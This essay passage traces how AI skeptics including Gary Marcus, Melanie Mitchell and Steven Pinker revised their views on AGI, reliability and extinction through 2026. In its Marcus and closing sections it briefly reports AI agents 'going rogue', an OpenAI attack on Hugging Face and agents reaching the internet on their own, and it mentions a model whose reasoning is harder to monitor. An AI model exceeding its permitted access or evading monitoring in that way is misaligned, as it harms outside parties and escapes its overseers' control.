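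He also gave the name "trillion pound baby fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that early growth will continue at the same rate, like a parent who notices that a baby has doubled in weight and expects it to keep doubling. An eight-pound baby that doubled in weight every four months would pass a trillion pounds at age twelve.

Every such curve must flatten eventually, but the comparison doesn't show when. We can predict roughly where a baby will stop growing because we know how much adults weigh. Nobody has similar knowledge about AI, and a curve that flattened well above human ability would not be reassuring. Marcus also acknowledged that METR's graph for 80% success has the same general shape, only lower.

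His point about reliability bears differently on different users. A bank can't use a program that ruins half its transactions. Someone trying to break into a bank can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is

1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 97%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a system that resists one may resist them all. Still, a machine too unreliable to replace an engineer can help a criminal. This supports Marcus's case for regulation better than his advice that there was "no need (yet?) to panic".

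He made one testable prediction in the post, that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, which tests how much paid online work AI can do.

### Was GPT-6 Astra general intelligence?

Marcus had already argued against early claims that AGI had arrived. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to an essay in *Nature* that made such a claim. Their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argued that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of unfamiliar situations. It cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Marcus and his colleagues thought people had since weakened the term to mean high test scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

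When OpenAI released Astra in September, Marcus published a "very tentative" list of reactions, reproduced in gleem's physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He thought Astra looked like "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the world while it works, as he had long said AI would need to. But he did not consider its success on ARC-AGI proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

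Three days after the release began, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticizes Marcus for not using the definition of AGI he had helped write. In this argument he used the tasks in his bet instead, several of which look more like superintelligence.

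The criticism is fair for the prizewinning books and screenplays but less fair for following a film, which most adults can do. The older definition that Marcus and his colleagues defend does not specify how many environments a machine must master, or how well, so two people could accept it and still disagree about Astra.

### Marcus on extinction and the accidents of 2026

Marcus's reactions to Astra included a worry about safety and the remark "I doubt the world is ready." The model's reasoning seemed harder to monitor than that of earlier systems, and he did not want more capable models to be monitored less. But he also noted that the model seemed easier to align, though he wasn't sure why.

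Marcus addressed extinction that same month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes his response. He disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". He also pointed out that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields they think it will come from. That is a reasonable complaint about a specific scenario, such as an engineered disease, but it matters less for the general argument that people may be unable to correct a machine far more capable than themselves, because that argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon.

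Marcus discussed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in an August 31 interview, PBS News' *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026). On the day of the White House accord, he returned to the program and said that self-regulation is "not enough" for AI safety (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later, he warned that AI will cost lives and that letting companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

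On October 24, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he returned to a question he had debated in March 2023. He listed fake pornography, scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that month, and thought it was now easy to argue that generative AI had been "a net detriment to society". He granted that it had affected employment less than some people expected, and that friends of his had gained a lot from it, mainly in programming. The post lists harms and benefits but gives no method for weighing them, so a reader who values the benefits more could reach the opposite conclusion.

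He then turned to the economics of AI. In 2023 he had warned that generative AI might fail as a business, because companies using the same methods would have to compete on price. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote in November that this was finally happening, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Even if he is right this time, unprofitable AI can still be dangerous. A collapse in investment would delay very capable systems but would not make them better at following instructions.

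### Mitchell in Toronto

Melanie Mitchell began publicly criticizing exaggerated claims soon after ChatGPT appeared. When Senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, Mitchell replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect.

She was more open-minded about what the models could do than she had been in 2019, when she thought it extremely unlikely that machines could match people at reading by learning only from online text. That month she and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, published a survey of the debate over whether language models understand language. They cited a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in the field, 51% of whom thought a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer did not take a side. They suggested that such models might have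 a different kind of understanding from humans, and that researchers needed new ways to study it.

Mitchell was firmer about extinction. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who wrote *Life 3.0*, argued for it. Mitchell had already debated the subject with Russell on the Munk Debates podcast.

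Bengio and Tegmark argued that companies might soon build machines more capable than people without knowing how to control them, and that malicious people could misuse them. LeCun answered that today's language models were far from human intelligence and that engineers would make later systems safe gradually, as they had with jet engines. Mitchell considered the scenarios speculative and repeated her objection to the idea of a brilliant machine without common sense. She also worried that talk of extinction would distract from the harms AI was already causing.

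About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterward. Under the Munk rules, the side that gains votes wins, so Mitchell and LeCun won although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The motion's wording makes the vote hard to interpret, since someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction within a century could honestly vote either way.

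Mitchell has continued the argument about ability in her newsletter and in columns for *Science*. In a 2024 column she described how little researchers agree on what AGI means, and in 2025 she asked whether the new "reasoning" models really reason or only imitate how people write when they reason. Her research group uses grid puzzles to study the same question. In August 2026 she was still asking for better tests, though she has not named a score that would convince her.

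### Pinker: "artificial stupidity"

Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated on Aaronson's blog in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence. Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI, took the possibility seriously. Pinker doubted that the term "general intelligence" was clear enough for the question to have an answer.

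ChatGPT's writing did surprise him. He told the Harvard Gazette in February 2023 that it was impressive how the program could produce plausible, well-organized prose without the explicit facts or goals that people might have thought necessary. This was a change from 2019, when he stressed that a translation network couldn't paraphrase a sentence.

His view of extinction stayed the same. In a podcast transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), he repeated his arguments about domination and about balancing goals, and called a machine that cured cancer by killing everyone "artificial stupidity". He also called the idea of a machine repeatedly improving its own intelligence incoherent, because he thinks it stretches "smarter" to mean "infallible and omniscient".

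That last objection applies to some versions of the story but not to David Chalmers's, which requires only skill at programming. Pinker's interviewer also suggested that a machine could already flood a city while regulating the water behind a dam, and according to the transcript Pinker agreed. In 2018 he had called this scenario self-refuting. He could say that today's machines are stupid enough to do it and a superintelligence would not be, but then any machine in between would be a real danger if people trusted it with a dam.

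Pinker's remedy was "don't let them have access to the grid." He did not propose rules for AI companies. If machines took people's jobs, he thought society "should be so lucky", provided governments found a way to support everyone, perhaps with a basic income. But he did not expect machines to replace workers quickly, because a system that works most of the time can still fail at a hand-painted detour sign. As evidence, he said no car could yet drive its owner to work while the owner read a magazine. That was true of his Tesla, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

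Later in the conversation, while discussing American democracy, Pinker recommended "worrying about foreseeable risks as a way of making them less likely to happen". In 2020, Russell had given him almost the same reason for worrying about AI. Pinker would presumably answer that the risk to democracy is foreseeable and the risk from superintelligence is not. If so, he and Russell disagree about the evidence for each danger rather than the value of worrying.

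In October 2025 Pinker still doubted AI's abilities. In *Steven Pinker*, an interview for The Times of London, Marriott (2025) reports that Pinker rarely used AI because its tendency to make things up was "built into the architecture". He was skeptical of the wilder predictions about office work for the same reason.

### Lee builds models, Davis and Shane test them

In 2023 Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that trained its own large language models, under the slogan "Make AGI Accessible and Beneficial to Everyone". The slogan is not a forecast, but it differs sharply from his statement in 2018 that nobody knew enough to estimate how far off general AI was. His 2021 book *AI 2041*, written with the science fiction author Chen Qiufan, combines stories set twenty years in the future with Lee's essays on the technology. At the time, he did not expect AGI by 2041.

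By early 2025 Lee's company had stopped training the largest models and turned to products for businesses, and it later built on models from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. It was now doing what Lee had said Chinese companies did best, applying a method that others had developed.

Fortune reported in 2024 that he stood by his 2017 prediction that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027. His book implied a much later date, 2033, and nothing in the 2026 employment figures suggests that the 2027 prediction will prove right.

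Davis has mostly tested models. In the summer of 2023, he and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original high school and college problems in science and mathematics, and let it use outside tools for mathematics and for running code. The tools helped a great deal, but GPT-4 often failed to put a problem into a form they could use. The result gave some support to the hybrid systems he and Marcus had recommended, but it also showed that connecting the model to the tools was a problem in itself.

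Janelle Shane has kept to small experiments on her blog. In 2023, she ran a passage from her own book through a program meant to detect AI writing, which rated it as probably machine-written. She advised people not to use such detectors for anything important, returning to her old theme that people trust programs too much.

### Who moved, and why

Marcus has moved further on regulation than the others. In 2019 he wrote a chapter on good engineering, and he has since written a book and campaigned for regulation. He attributes this change to what companies have done with unreliable machines, and he still says AGI is not close. Mitchell has changed her view of AI's abilities. She now considers it an open question whether a network trained on text can understand anything, and she bases this on experiments. Lee's company made AGI its goal, while he kept his alarming forecast about work.

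Pinker's views have changed least. His main reasons rest on what the word "intelligence" means, so no new model can refute them. His argument about reliability does depend on facts, and Marcus makes nearly the same one. Both think that language models fail too often to be trusted. Pinker concludes that AI will change the world more slowly than people expect, while Marcus concludes that governments should stop companies from relying on it too soon. These conclusions are compatible, but only Marcus's addresses companies that rely on the models despite their failures.

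None of the six seems to have said publicly that extinction is now likely or near. Marcus is the only one whose comments on the Hugging Face attack are easy to find. Pinker's advice to keep AI away from the grid assumes that people decide what a machine can reach, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet on their own.
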